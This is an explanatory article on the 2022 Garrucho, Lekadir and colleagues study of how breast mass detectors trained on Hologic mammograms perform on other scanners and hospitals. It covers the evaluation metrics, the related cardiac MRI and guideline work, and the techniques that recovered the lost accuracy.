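# Mammography AI at unseen scanners and sites: the 2022 domain generalization study by Garrucho, Lekadir and colleagues

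## What was known by 2021 about imaging AI at new hospitals

Karim Lekadir is a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Lab of the University of Barcelona and the last author of *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography* (2022), by Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues. The group trained software detectors to find breast masses on X-ray images from one manufacturer's scanners, then tested them on images from other scanners and hospitals. Most of the detectors lost a good deal of accuracy, and the group also examined how much of the loss better training could recover.

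### Mammograms, masses and domains

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes use mammograms to find cancer early, and usually take two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. Cancer can show up as specks of calcium, distorted tissue, an asymmetry, or a mass. A mass is a lump-like abnormality that may be benign or malignant.

A mass detector is a program that draws boxes around likely masses in a mammogram and gives each box a confidence score. Modern detectors are neural networks. Developers train the network on thousands of mammograms in which experts have boxed the masses, adjusting its internal weights until its boxes match theirs. The network learns whatever patterns in the pixel values go with the experts' boxes, without a written rule for what a mass looks like, so some of those patterns may come from the scanner rather than the breast.

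Manufacturers build their scanners and process the raw X-ray signal differently, so the same breast can look different on two machines. In the images Garrucho and colleagues compared, the most visible differences were in overall brightness and in the contrast between glandular and fatty tissue. Brightness values are a network's only input, and the common convolutional type is known to be sensitive to shifts in them.

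A domain is a group of images that share a source. The 2022 study treats images from Hologic scanners in OPTIMAM, a British screening database, as one domain and those from OPTIMAM's Siemens scanners as another. INbreast, a small Portuguese database from a single centre, is its own domain. Domain shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later used on.

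Acquisition shift comes from the scanner, its settings or its image processing. If a woman has a mammogram on a Hologic machine and another on a GE machine a week later, the two images differ in brightness and contrast, even though her breast and any mass in it have not changed.

Covariate shift comes from a different mix of cases. In the Hologic images, 9% of the masses were benign and fewer than 1% measured under 5 millimetres. In BCDR, a database from a hospital in Porto, 55% were benign and 15% were under 5 millimetres, and the patients were younger. A detector trained on very few masses that small may well miss one, even on an identical scanner. Breast density can have a similar effect because dense tissue hides masses. The sensitivity of mammography in general falls by more than 20% in dense breasts.

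Real domains usually differ in both scanner and cases. BCDR's images came from a Siemens scanner, and its cases also differ from those in the Hologic set, so either difference could explain a poor score on BCDR. The cause matters in practice because adjusting an image's brightness may undo the effect of a different scanner but cannot make up for a lack of small masses in the training data.

### How a detector is scored

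Garrucho and colleagues counted a predicted box as a hit if its intersection over union with the expert's box exceeded 10%. This usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The threshold is lenient, since general computer vision typically requires 50%. Two boxes of equal size pass once they share a little over 18% of their area, and a box nine times as large as the expert's passes if it contains the expert's box whole. Garrucho and colleagues defend the choice by citing earlier work and their own check that a stricter threshold lowered the score. That check is a weak argument, because a stricter threshold can never raise the score. A better reason is that a detector is meant to direct a radiologist's eye to a spot, and a rough box is often enough for that.

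Sensitivity, which the paper calls the true positive rate, is the share of annotated masses that the detector finds. A detector could find every mass by covering the image with boxes, so the study pairs sensitivity with false positives per image, the average number of wrong marks on each image.

If a detector finds 80 of the 100 masses in a set of 100 images and makes 75 false marks, its sensitivity is 80/100 = 0.80 at 75/100 = 0.75 false positives per image. The study measures sensitivity at this rate, the lower end of the 0.75 to 0.85 range that makers of commercial systems typically use.

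The operator can shift this balance by changing the confidence threshold a box must meet before it appears. A higher threshold might leave only 25 wrong marks but find only 60 masses, which is a sensitivity of 0.60 at 0.25 false positives per image. Plotting all such pairs gives the free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve. The study summarises it by the area under the curve between 0 and 1 false positives per image. Because that range is one unit wide, the FROC area equals the average sensitivity across it and runs from 0 to 1. Two detectors can both have a sensitivity of 0.80 at 0.75 false positives per image and still differ in area if one already finds most of its masses at a very low false-positive rate.

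The paper labels this FROC area "AUC", which readers could confuse with the more familiar ROC AUC. ROC AUC measures how well a model sorts cases into two classes, and guessing would score 0.5. The FROC area has no 0.5 baseline, so a useless detector scores close to 0.

### How rarely developers tested elsewhere

External validation means testing a model on data from a source not used to build it. In their 2019 paper *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Kim and colleagues reviewed 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI from January to mid-August 2018. Only 31 of them, or 6%, included external validation.

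None of those 31 studies had all three features that Kim and colleagues looked for in a proper clinical test: outside data from several institutions, prospectively gathered data, and a diagnostic cohort design, in which the patients are a natural run of people who need the test rather than a hand-picked set of known sick and known healthy people. AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*, a trade-press report on the review, quotes Kim and colleagues on why they wanted several institutions. Hospital systems vary, and the test has to show that an algorithm can cope with the expected variety.

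The 6% share comes from one period and one set of inclusion rules. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, puts the share at 31%, although more than a third of the studies behind that number used a public dataset as their outside source. In 77 studies, the reviewers could compare a model's performance at its home institution with its performance at an outside one. The average drop was 6%, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Most models tested this way therefore had a tolerable drop, but a minority failed badly. It is unknown whether the same held for the many untested models, and there is some reason to suspect that developers publish outside tests more readily when they go well.

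External validation has since become more common, though unevenly. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports it in 75.8% of the studies it covers. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, on a layered form of mammography, reports it in 8 of 13 studies, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reports it in 2 of 61.

Before the 2022 study, the evidence on mammography AI was mixed. Garrucho and colleagues cite a comparison with 101 radiologists in which an AI system detected cancer about as accurately as the average reader. They contrast this with an assessment of algorithms from 126 teams, on mammograms from the United States and Sweden, in which the best methods did not improve on the radiologists' sensitivity. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who tested six network designs on four mammography datasets and found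 that high performance on the training dataset did not carry over to outside datasets, regardless of design or training technique.

### The M&Ms study of heart scans

The most direct test of the scanner problem by 2021 was a heart imaging competition known as M&Ms. Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021), with Lekadir as last author, reported on it in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*. They assembled 375 magnetic resonance (MRI) scans from six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada, made on scanners from Siemens, Philips, GE and Canon. The task was segmentation, which here meant tracing the outlines of the two main chambers and the heart muscle. The main score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the software's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. A perfect match scores 1.

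Before the competition, the organisers ran a small experiment with a standard network, the U-Net. They trained it separately on each manufacturer's scans, using 30 people's scans for each version, and tested every version on all four manufacturers' scans. Models trained on Siemens scans transferred fairly well, while those trained on Philips scans transferred poorly. This experiment is probably the source of the claim, repeated in later guidance, that models trained on one manufacturer's heart scans lose up to 40% of their performance on another's. The M&Ms paper does not give that number in its text and shows the results only as a colour-coded grid.

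In the competition itself, the losses were mostly much smaller. Teams received 150 annotated scans, half from Siemens and half from Philips, plus 25 unannotated scans from GE and none from Canon. The organisers tested 14 entries and two of their own baseline models on 40 scans from each manufacturer. The table compares average Dice scores on GE and Canon scans with those on Siemens and Philips scans.

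| Model | Change on GE scans | Change on Canon scans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline U-Net, no augmentation | −6.0% | −1.3% |
| Baseline nnU-Net, standard augmentation | −2.7% | −1.3% |
| Top-ranked entry | −1.7% | −1.6% |
| Weakest entry | +2.3% | −50.9% |

Differences in training probably explain much of the gap between 40% and 6%. The single-manufacturer models were trained on images of 30 people from one kind of scanner, while the competition models were trained on images of 150 people from two kinds. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of more varied scanners from the benefit of more data. The 40% figure is the more relevant warning for a developer who has images from only one manufacturer.

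Half of the entries did worse overall than the simpler baselines, which Campello and colleagues attributed to overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training images too closely. Training on one manufacturer's scans also did not ensure accuracy on that manufacturer's other scanners. All the Siemens training scans came from one hospital in Barcelona, and accuracy fell on Siemens scans from Montreal, where the scanner was a different model with twice the magnetic field strength.

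### The robustness advice in FUTURE-AI

In September 2021, Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues published *FUTURE-AI*, a set of guidelines for medical imaging AI based on experience from five large European research projects. *FUTURE-AI* groups its advice under six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and includes a 55-point checklist. They described it as a living document, and a wider group later reworked it into a consensus guideline.

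They called a model robust if it kept its accuracy under the highly variable conditions of real use, outside the controlled setting where its developers built it. Their list of what varies began with scanner manufacturers, followed by each hospital's chosen settings, the operator's skill, the patient's anatomy and ability to lie still, and chance events, such as a technician forgetting to take the electrode connectors off a patient's chest before an X-ray. They added that annotations also vary, because experts draw outlines differently.

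They cited two results as evidence on scanners, the 40% figure from M&Ms and a study of prostate cancer classification. In the prostate study, the ROC AUC fell from 0.75 on data from the same centre or scanner to 0.54 on outside data, which is barely better than guessing.

Nine of the 55 points concern robustness, and three of these bear directly on the 2022 mammography study.

Point 39 is that developers should harmonise images, meaning process them to make them more alike, where hospitals cannot agree on how to take them. A simple way is to adjust an image's histogram, the number of pixels at each brightness, to match a reference. More complex methods use neural networks to redraw an image in the style of another scanner. Lekadir and colleagues also wanted developers to report how much variation harmonisation had removed.

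Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images. Some alterations are spatial, such as rotating, flipping or stretching. Others leave the anatomy in place and change its appearance through blur, noise, brightness or contrast, so that the network trains on a wider range of images than a single scanner produces. Results from the M&Ms challenge support augmentation. The three top-ranked teams all used both kinds, and none used a method that explicitly adapts a model to a new domain. But Campello and colleagues warned that altering brightness and contrast cannot reproduce every imaging protocol in use, and results were still steadier on scanners from the training set.

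Point 45 of the guidelines recommends training and evaluating models on data from several hospitals, manufacturers and protocols. The M&Ms results also support this, since accuracy was highest for hospitals that had contributed annotated training scans, and lowest and most erratic for those that had contributed none. If hospitals cannot share images, the guidelines suggest federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model locally and shares only the updated model.

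Many developers cannot follow point 45 when they train a model. Public collections of medical images are scarce and hospitals restrict access to their own, so a group may have plenty of images from one source and few or none from anywhere else. Single-source domain generalization means training on one domain so that the model also works on domains it has never seen. These developers can still use harmonisation and augmentation, but in 2021 there was little evidence that either helped in X-ray imaging. Garrucho and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues of eight domain generalization techniques, none of which significantly improved performance on chest X-rays from new sites. The benchmark did not include harmonising the brightness scale, and Garrucho and colleagues knew of no earlier study of single-source domain generalization in mammography.

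## How eight mass detectors performed on unseen mammograms in 2022

To test single-source training, Garrucho and colleagues gathered 4,352 mammograms from 2,382 patients in six domains. They trained eight detectors on the largest domain, OPTIMAM's Hologic images, then tested each one on held-out Hologic images and on the other five domains.

### The six domains

| Domain | Patients | Mammograms | Annotated masses |
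|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM Hologic (training domain) | 1,924 | 3,446 | 3,603 |
| OPTIMAM Siemens | 65 | 120 | 126 |
| OPTIMAM GE | 45 | 83 | 85 |
| OPTIMAM Philips | 208 | 407 | 419 |
| INbreast | 50 | 107 | 116 |
| BCDR | 90 | 189 | 199 |

Hologic images make up 79% of the total. The five unseen domains together contain only 906 images, nearly half from Philips scanners.

OPTIMAM's images came from three screening centres, in Guildford, south-west London and Cambridge, according to *OPTIMAM Mammography Image Database* (2020) by Halling-Brown, Warren and colleagues. By 2020 the database covered 173,319 women, of whom 154,832 had normal breasts. Experienced readers had marked the position of 7,143 lesions, including about 60% of the cancers found by screening. Garrucho and colleagues started with a subset of 3,500 malignant and 500 benign cases, kept only those with an annotated mass, and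 split them by scanner manufacturer.

The two Portuguese databases, INbreast and BCDR, are much smaller. INbreast has 115 cases, 50 of them with masses. Most of its lesions have no biopsy result, so the label "malignant" is based on the radiologist's score on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. All 90 BCDR patients in the study had biopsy-proven masses. The study counts the two databases as separate domains, although both come from the same Porto hospital, Centro Hospitalar São João, and the same scanner model, the Siemens MammoNovation.

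### Training on Hologic images alone

Other developers had already trained all eight detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. A network trained this way can pick out edges, textures and outlines, so it needs fewer mammograms to learn what a mass looks like. Garrucho and colleagues then fine-tuned each detector, or trained it further, on Hologic mammograms.

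Garrucho and colleagues used 70% of the Hologic cases for training, 10% for choosing which version of each detector to keep, and 20% for testing. No case appeared in more than one group, and the groups had similar shares of benign masses and of masses that radiologists find hard to see. They report a training set of 2,864 mammograms, which doesn't match the 70% share, since 70% of 3,446 is only about 2,400.

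The original images were as large as 4,084 by 3,328 pixels. Before training, the researchers cropped each one to the breast and shrank it to fit within 1,333 by 800 pixels. The only augmentation at this stage was random flipping, so training did not prepare the detectors for differences in brightness or contrast. Each view was a separate input, so a detector could not check a suspicious spot against the other view of the same breast, as a radiologist would.

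The detectors fall into three families, which differ in how they arrive at a box.

An anchor-based detector covers the image with a dense grid of template boxes, called anchors, in preset sizes and shapes. It estimates which anchors contain an object and adjusts their edges to fit. Faster R-CNN, the only anchor-based detector in the study, does this in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions, and another classifies and refines them. The preset sizes have to suit the objects. Garrucho and colleagues used the settings recommended in *Deep learning for mass detection in Full Field*, in which Agarwal, Díaz and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on Hologic mammograms.

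An anchor-free detector predicts boxes without these preset templates. Garrucho and colleagues classed five detectors as anchor-free: ATSS, PAA, VFNet, AutoAssign and YOLOF. Several of them differ mainly in the rule for choosing which candidate locations count as correct examples of an object during training. The division between anchor-free and anchor-based detectors isn't sharp. ATSS was designed to bridge the two families, and PAA stands for Probabilistic Anchor Assignment.

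The other two detectors use a Transformer, a network whose self-attention lets every part of the input affect how every other part is processed. DETR (detection Transformer) has a fixed set of queries, each of which returns one box or nothing. Deformable DETR speeds up training by restricting each query to a few sampling points around a reference position. It converged after 10 passes through the training images, while DETR took 48.

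### Results on the unseen domains

The table gives each detector's sensitivity at 0.75 false positives per image and, in the last column, its average FROC area over the five unseen domains.

| Detector | Hologic | Siemens | GE | Philips | INbreast | BCDR | Unseen FROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.732 | 0.77 |
| DETR | 0.942 | 0.972 | 0.681 | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.698 | 0.73 |
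| VFNet | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.777 | 0.652 | 0.812 | 0.672 | 0.69 |
| AutoAssign | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.672 | 0.67 |
| YOLOF | 0.938 | 0.908 | 0.701 | 0.683 | 0.702 | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| ATSS | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.678 | 0.629 | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.386 | 0.319 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.48 |
| PAA | 0.929 | 0.917 | 0.251 | 0.338 | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.48 |

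All eight detectors exceeded a sensitivity of 0.90 on the Hologic test images and stayed within about 0.03 of their Hologic scores on OPTIMAM's Siemens images, where four did slightly better. Every detector lost sensitivity on the other four domains. Faster R-CNN fell from 0.902 on Hologic images to 0.319 on Philips images, where it found about 134 of the 419 masses. Deformable DETR found about 337 of them, but its sensitivity fell from 0.948 to 0.804, and to 0.732 on BCDR.

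Garrucho and colleagues summarise each detector by its average FROC area over all six domains, which ranges from 0.54 for Faster R-CNN to 0.79 for Deformable DETR. That average includes the Hologic test images, so it overstates performance on unseen domains. Over the five unseen domains alone, Faster R-CNN averages about 0.48 and Deformable DETR about 0.77.

The detectors' scores on Hologic images predicted their ranking on other images fairly well, but predicted the gaps between them very poorly. ATSS and PAA differed by only 0.002 on Hologic images, but on GE images ATSS found 68% of the masses and PAA found 25%.

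The detectors had little trouble with the Siemens images in OPTIMAM. To explain this, Garrucho and colleagues suggest only that this domain probably differs least from the Hologic one. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They trained a network on OPTIMAM's Hologic images to recognise dense breasts. Its ROC AUC was 0.98 on Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens and 0.56 on GE, which is barely better than guessing. They note that Hologic and Siemens both use amorphous selenium X-ray detectors with 70-micrometre pixels, while GE uses a caesium iodide detector with 100-micrometre pixels. But manufacturers also process their images differently, and Hickman and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

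A scanner's detector material cannot fully explain how well a model finds masses, and knowing the manufacturer is not enough to predict it. Faster R-CNN's sensitivity was 0.889 on OPTIMAM's Siemens images but 0.453 on INbreast's, which also come from a Siemens scanner with an amorphous selenium detector.

In earlier work, Agarwal and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 0.91 for their Faster R-CNN on GE images, far above the 0.386 in the table. But they had trained it further on GE images, whereas the 2022 detector was tested without such training. They also allowed 1.69 false positives per image, more than twice the rate used in the 2022 study.

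### Whether the Transformer deserves the credit

Garrucho and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the detectors differed in performance. The test ranks the eight detectors by FROC area within each domain and measures whether the ranks agree across domains more than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.000005, so agreement this strong would be very unlikely if the detectors were equally good.

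The Friedman test does not identify which detectors differ. Garrucho and colleagues describe a follow-up test that does, the Nemenyi test, but report no result from it. A rough version can be calculated from their published areas. For *k* detectors and *N* domains, two average ranks must differ by at least *q*√(*k*(*k*+1)/(6*N*)) to be significantly different, where *q* is about 3.03 for eight detectors at the usual 5% level. With six domains, the threshold is about 4.3 places. The average rank is 1.2 for Deformable DETR, 2.8 for DETR, 3.4 for VFNet, 7.1 for PAA and 7.8 for Faster R-CNN. Deformable DETR is therefore clearly better than the bottom two, but six domains are too few to separate it from DETR, VFNet, AutoAssign or YOLOF.

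The two Transformer-based detectors had the highest averages on unseen domains. Garrucho and colleagues conclude that such detectors generalised better in their setting, but say it would be misleading to attribute this to the architecture itself. A broader comparison had found Transformers no more robust than convolutional networks, although some earlier studies had credited self-attention with making image models more robust. The paper also cites Pinto and colleagues, who found that pre-training mattered more than architecture and that a convolutional network with enough of it could beat the Transformers.

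The experiment gives more reasons for caution. Both DETR models use a conventional convolutional network, ResNet-50, to extract image features before the Transformer processes them. They were also trained with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) from the other six detectors. Garrucho and colleagues concede that very careful tuning might bring the others closer to Deformable DETR. A detector's family is also a weak guide to its performance, since the anchor-free group includes both VFNet, which came third on unseen domains, and PAA, which came last.

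### Weak points in the test design

The GE results are the least precise because they come from only 83 images. The 95% confidence interval for Deformable DETR's sensitivity runs from 0.680 to 0.862, so VFNet's tiny lead there could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval's width matches a formula that treats every image as independent. The 83 images come from 45 patients, and a mass that is hard to see in one view is often hard to see in the other. The biggest drops in sensitivity are still too large to be chance. Faster R-CNN's interval on GE images is 0.280 to 0.491, far below its Hologic score.

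A more serious gap is that every case in the study has a mass, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the detectors would raise in ordinary screening, where most women have nothing wrong. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) gives a rate of 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in 2024/25. If a detector made 0.75 false marks per image in ordinary screening, it would make 3,000 false marks among 1,000 women with four images each, and there would be about nine cancers to find. The true number of false marks could be higher or lower. OPTIMAM holds plenty of normal mammograms, so someone could use them to measure it.

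The sensitivities also depend on choosing a suitable confidence threshold for each domain. Garrucho and colleagues drew a separate FROC curve for each domain and read off the sensitivity at 0.75 false positives per image. The threshold that produces this rate on Hologic images may produce a different rate on Philips images. A hospital that kept the detector's original threshold could therefore get more false marks or more missed masses than the table indicates. It would need its own annotated images to correct the threshold.

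Three of the five unseen domains are new manufacturers within OPTIMAM, and their images come from the same screening programme and the same three centres as the rest of the database. This helps to isolate the effect of the scanner, but it leaves out much of what changes when software moves to another hospital. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* reports thirteen contributing centres by 2025, so it should now be easier to test on held-out centres.

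Even within OPTIMAM, images from different scanners differ in other ways. All the Philips masses in the study are malignant, compared with 91% of the Hologic ones. *Predicting Breast Cancer Risk Using Radiomics Features of Mammography Images*, which used another subset of the database, also reports a higher share of malignant cases among Philips images than among other manufacturers' images, so it uses only Hologic images. Breast density might differ too, but the density category is missing for 62% of the Philips masses and 80% of the Siemens ones.

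In the Portuguese domains, the country, hospital, annotators and mix of cases all change together. The file format also changes in BCDR, whose images Garrucho and colleagues could get only as 8-bit files, which allow 256 levels of brightness. Moura, Guevara López and colleagues (2013), in *Benchmarking Datasets for Breast Cancer Computer-Aided Diagnosis (CADx)*, describe the same collection as 14-bit, which allows 16,384. Some detail may have been lost in conversion, although neither paper mentions one. INbreast and BCDR share a country, hospital and scanner model, so these can't explain why Deformable DETR scored 0.858 on INbreast but 0.732 on BCDR. The cases, annotations and files remain possible causes.

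Garrucho and colleagues chose Deformable DETR as the baseline for their later experiments because of its scores on the unseen domains. No detector had trained on those images, but using them to choose the detector makes the baseline's 0.77 a somewhat optimistic estimate for a truly new site. A developer with only Hologic images could not have chosen this way and might reasonably have picked AutoAssign, which had the same FROC area as Deformable DETR on those images (0.91) and slightly higher sensitivity. AutoAssign averaged 0.67 on the unseen domains.

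## Which methods recovered the lost performance

Garrucho and colleagues took Deformable DETR, their best detector on the unseen domains, and retrained it on the same Hologic images with five techniques meant to make it depend less on the scanner. Intensity scale standardization changes every image before it reaches the detector, in training and in use. Cutout, RandConv and MixStyle add variety during training only. The Swin Transformer replaces the part of the network that extracts image features.

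### Matching the brightness scale

Intensity scale standardization comes from MRI, where two scans of the same patient on the same machine can differ in brightness, so a given intensity value does not reliably indicate a particular tissue. *New variants of a method of MRI scale standardization* (Nyúl, Udupa and Zhang, 2000) describes ways to remap scans so that similar values represent similar tissue.

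The method first learns a standard histogram from the training images. It finds the brightness at a set of landmarks in each image's histogram, then averages each landmark over all the images. *Evaluating the Impact of Intensity Normalization on MR Image Synthesis* (2018) describes a version with landmarks at the 1st percentile, every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th, and the 99th. The 10th percentile is the brightness that 10% of the pixels fall below. Garrucho and colleagues do not list the landmarks they used.

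The second step finds the same landmarks in a new image and moves them to their standard values. Pixels between two landmarks move in proportion. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are neighbouring landmarks in the new image and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard values, a pixel of brightness *v* becomes

*s*₁ + (*v* − *p*₁) × (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

In an invented example, landmarks at 100 and 300 in a GE image map to 200 and 500. A pixel with a value of 200 is halfway between the old landmarks, so it becomes 350, halfway between the new ones.

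The landmarks come from each new image, so a hospital can use the method from its first mammogram without collecting or annotating any data. The drawback is that histograms also vary with anatomy. A dense breast has more bright pixels than a fatty one, and mapping both to the same standard removes some of that difference.

### Adding variety during training

Cutout blanks out random squares of the training images. If a square covers a dog's head, the network has to learn from the rest of the dog. DeVries and Taylor (2017) introduced the method for small photographs in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. On one collection, they covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, which is a quarter of the picture if the square fell entirely inside it.

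The mammography version is quite different. Garrucho and colleagues tried squares from 1 to 5 pixels wide and removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the pixels. Removing 10% in squares of 1 or 2 pixels worked best and avoided hiding small masses. They acknowledge that this amounts to scattering dark specks over the image. It probably helps by making the model more tolerant of noise, because neighbouring pixels still carry most of the missing information.

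RandConv filters the training image with random weights. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) draw new weights each time, so the network trains on the same shapes with different textures. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels around it, and the filter's width sets the size of the smallest shape it preserves. They also offer a milder version that blends the filtered image with the original as α*I* + (1 − α)(*I* ∗ Θ), where *I* is the original image, Θ is the random filter, ∗ is the filtering operation and α is between 0 and 1.

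This may suit colour photographs better than mammograms. On a greyscale image, a filter one pixel wide multiplies every pixel by the same random number. Half the time that number is negative, which turns bright tissue dark. Garrucho and colleagues used filters 1, 3 and 5 pixels wide and an α of 0.5, which softens the effect, but still suspected the brightness changes looked unrealistic.

MixStyle works on the network's internal signals. A convolutional network turns an image into many feature maps, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, start from the observation that the mean and standard deviation of each map in the early layers mostly reflect an image's style, such as its colour and texture. They give each image *x* a random partner *x̃* from the same training batch and mix the two sets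 of statistics:

σ_mix = λσ(*x*) + (1 − λ)σ(*x̃*)

μ_mix = λμ(*x*) + (1 − λ)μ(*x̃*)

MixStyle(*x*) = σ_mix × (*x* − μ(*x*)) / σ(*x*) + μ_mix

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose a map has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, its partner has mean 4 and standard deviation 3, and λ is 0.75. The mixed mean is then 2.5 and the mixed standard deviation is 1.5. A value of 3 in the first map becomes 4, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. The pattern of high and low values stays the same. Zhou and colleagues apply this step half the time during training and never when the trained model is in use.

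MixStyle raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8% in tests where a model trained on three kinds of picture and was tested on a fourth, with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches as the four kinds. It did not use labels for the kind of picture. When a detector is trained only on Hologic mammograms, MixStyle can only mix the image statistics of one Hologic image with those of another. Each mixed statistic lies between the two original values, so the method cannot produce a style outside the range of the Hologic images.

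MixStyle may have had no effect in the mammography study. Garrucho and colleagues report a batch size of 2 in their description of training, but 1 in their table of computing requirements, which includes a pipeline with MixStyle. With a batch size of 1, MixStyle can only mix an image with itself, which leaves the image unchanged.

### Replacing the feature extractor

Garrucho and colleagues replaced ResNet-50, Deformable DETR's usual feature extractor, with the Swin Transformer, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) designed as a general-purpose image network. Swin cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and applies self-attention within small windows, normally 7 by 7 patches. The next layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that information can pass between the previous windows. The network merges each group of four neighbouring patches at three points, so its later layers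 cover larger areas. Its feature maps have the same resolutions as ResNet's, which makes the swap easy.

The fixed-size windows keep computation manageable because the number of patch comparisons grows in direct proportion to the number of patches. It would grow with the square of that number if every patch attended to every other.

### Scores on the unseen domains

The table gives FROC areas. The last column averages all six domains.

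| Technique | Hologic | Siemens | GE | Philips | INbreast | BCDR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Deformable DETR | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Standardization | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Cutout | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| MixStyle | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
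| RandConv | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Standardization + Cutout | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Standardization + Cutout + MixStyle | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Standardization + Cutout + Swin | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Standardization was the most effective single technique. The baseline scored 0.20 lower on GE images than on Hologic images, and standardization recovered 0.18 of this gap. On Philips images it recovered about two-thirds of the gap, and at 0.75 false positives per image the detector found about 375 of the 419 masses, up from 337. The Hologic score did not change, so any real anatomical differences that standardization removed mattered little on those images. Sensitivity on OPTIMAM's Siemens images fell from 0.964 to 0.931, but this is a difference of about four masses and could be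 due to chance.

These results suggest that much of the loss on GE, Philips and INbreast images came from brightness alone. They also support the FUTURE-AI advice to harmonise images.

Random brightness changes were much less successful. RandConv lowered the score in every domain except GE. Garrucho and colleagues also tried histogram equalization, which spreads an image's brightness values more evenly, and inverting the brightness scale. Both made the detector so much worse that the researchers left out the scores. These results don't rule out brightness augmentation in general, because the researchers report no scores for the milder brightness and contrast changes common in medical imaging.

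The Swin Transformer nearly matched standardization, but part of its gain may simply come from its larger size. It has 88 million adjustable weights, compared with 25.6 million in ResNet-50, and it also raised the Hologic score. Combined with standardization and Cutout, it processed 3.1 images per second, while the MixStyle pipeline processed 11.6 and scored only 0.01 lower on average. Garrucho and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on a clinic's hardware and need for speed.

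Garrucho and colleagues report no repeat training runs or significance tests for these comparisons, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. They also don't state which images they used to tune the Cutout and RandConv settings. If they used the unseen domains, as they did to choose the baseline, these results are optimistic too. This is less of a concern for the gain from standardization, because they describe no search over its settings.

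### Why BCDR did not improve

Although INbreast and BCDR share a hospital and a scanner model, standardization raised performance on INbreast from 0.81 to 0.94 but left it at 0.65 on BCDR. The best combination reached only 0.68 on BCDR.

Garrucho and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting the masses into groups and measuring the sensitivity of the MixStyle pipeline in each. In BCDR it found 89% of malignant masses but only 56% of benign ones. Size made a larger difference:

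| Mass diameter | Share of BCDR masses | Sensitivity, BCDR | Sensitivity, Hologic | Sensitivity, INbreast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 15% | 0.276 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 5–10 mm | 24% | 0.542 | 0.954 | 1 |
| 10–15 mm | 14% | 0.750 | 0.922 | 1 |
| 15–20 mm | 8% | 0.938 | 0.954 | 1 |
| 20–30 mm | 14% | 0.964 | 0.950 | 1 |
| Over 30 mm | 25% | 0.880 | 0.987 | 1 |

Garrucho and colleagues conclude that BCDR's higher proportion of small masses lowered the detector's performance more than differences in image acquisition did. The Hologic images used for training contained almost no masses under 5 millimetres.

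The mix of mass sizes explains only roughly two-fifths of the loss. If the detector had found BCDR's masses at the same rates as Hologic masses of the same size, its overall sensitivity would have been about 0.86, but it was 0.726, compared with 0.950 on Hologic images. The published figures imply that the detector missed a little over 20 BCDR masses under 5 millimetres and about as many between 5 and 10. A lack of training examples doesn't explain the misses in the larger group well, since 19% of the Hologic masses were in that range and the detector found 95% of those in the test set.

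Benign masses were rare in training, but they can't be the whole problem either, because the detector found every one in INbreast, where they make up 35% of masses. The comparison is imperfect because all of BCDR's masses had a biopsy, unlike most of INbreast's, so BCDR's benign masses may have been less obvious. INbreast is also a weak test of the size explanation, because only about two of its masses were under 5 millimetres.

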